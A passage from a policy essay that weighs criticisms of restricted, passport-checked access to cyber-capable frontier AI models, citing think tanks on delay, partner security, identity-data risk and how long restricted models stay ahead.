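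Critics object first to the delay. The R Street Institute, a US think tank, argues that banks, hospitals and utilities stay exposed while they wait for the best tools, and that attackers carry on in the meantime. This objection is stronger against months of restricted release than against a five-minute passport check, but it does apply to hunters who fail the check and cannot appeal.

Other critics think deciding who gets access is too small a part of the problem. Lawfare contrasts Anthropic's small initial group with OpenAI's broader program and finds that neither has a concrete plan for turning access into protection for the organizations that need it most. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, support restricted access but raise a similar concern. They add that the restrictions make approved partners a valuable target, since an attacker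 who breaks into one may get the model.

Other objections concern who controls the decision and the data. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, warns that governments are moving the question of access out of open politics and into national security. Identity records could make that shift easier, because a developer that has Lena's passport can exclude her by nationality as soon as a government tells it to. Kolas (2026), in *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem*, adds that even privacy-protecting systems usually begin with an ordinary document check, which leaves data for hackers to steal. Kolas is writing about age limits, but an access program that starts with a passport has the same weakness.

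Much of this disagreement depends on how long a restricted model stays ahead of freely available ones. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt cite estimates from the first half of 2026 that put Chinese models three to seven months behind American ones. If a comparable model without restrictions appears after six months, a misuser the check stops in January can start in July. The value of that delay depends on how many flaws defenders fix in the meantime. A software company may fix hundreds, but hospitals and utilities need their systems running all day, so they may still be exposed to many of the same flaws in July.
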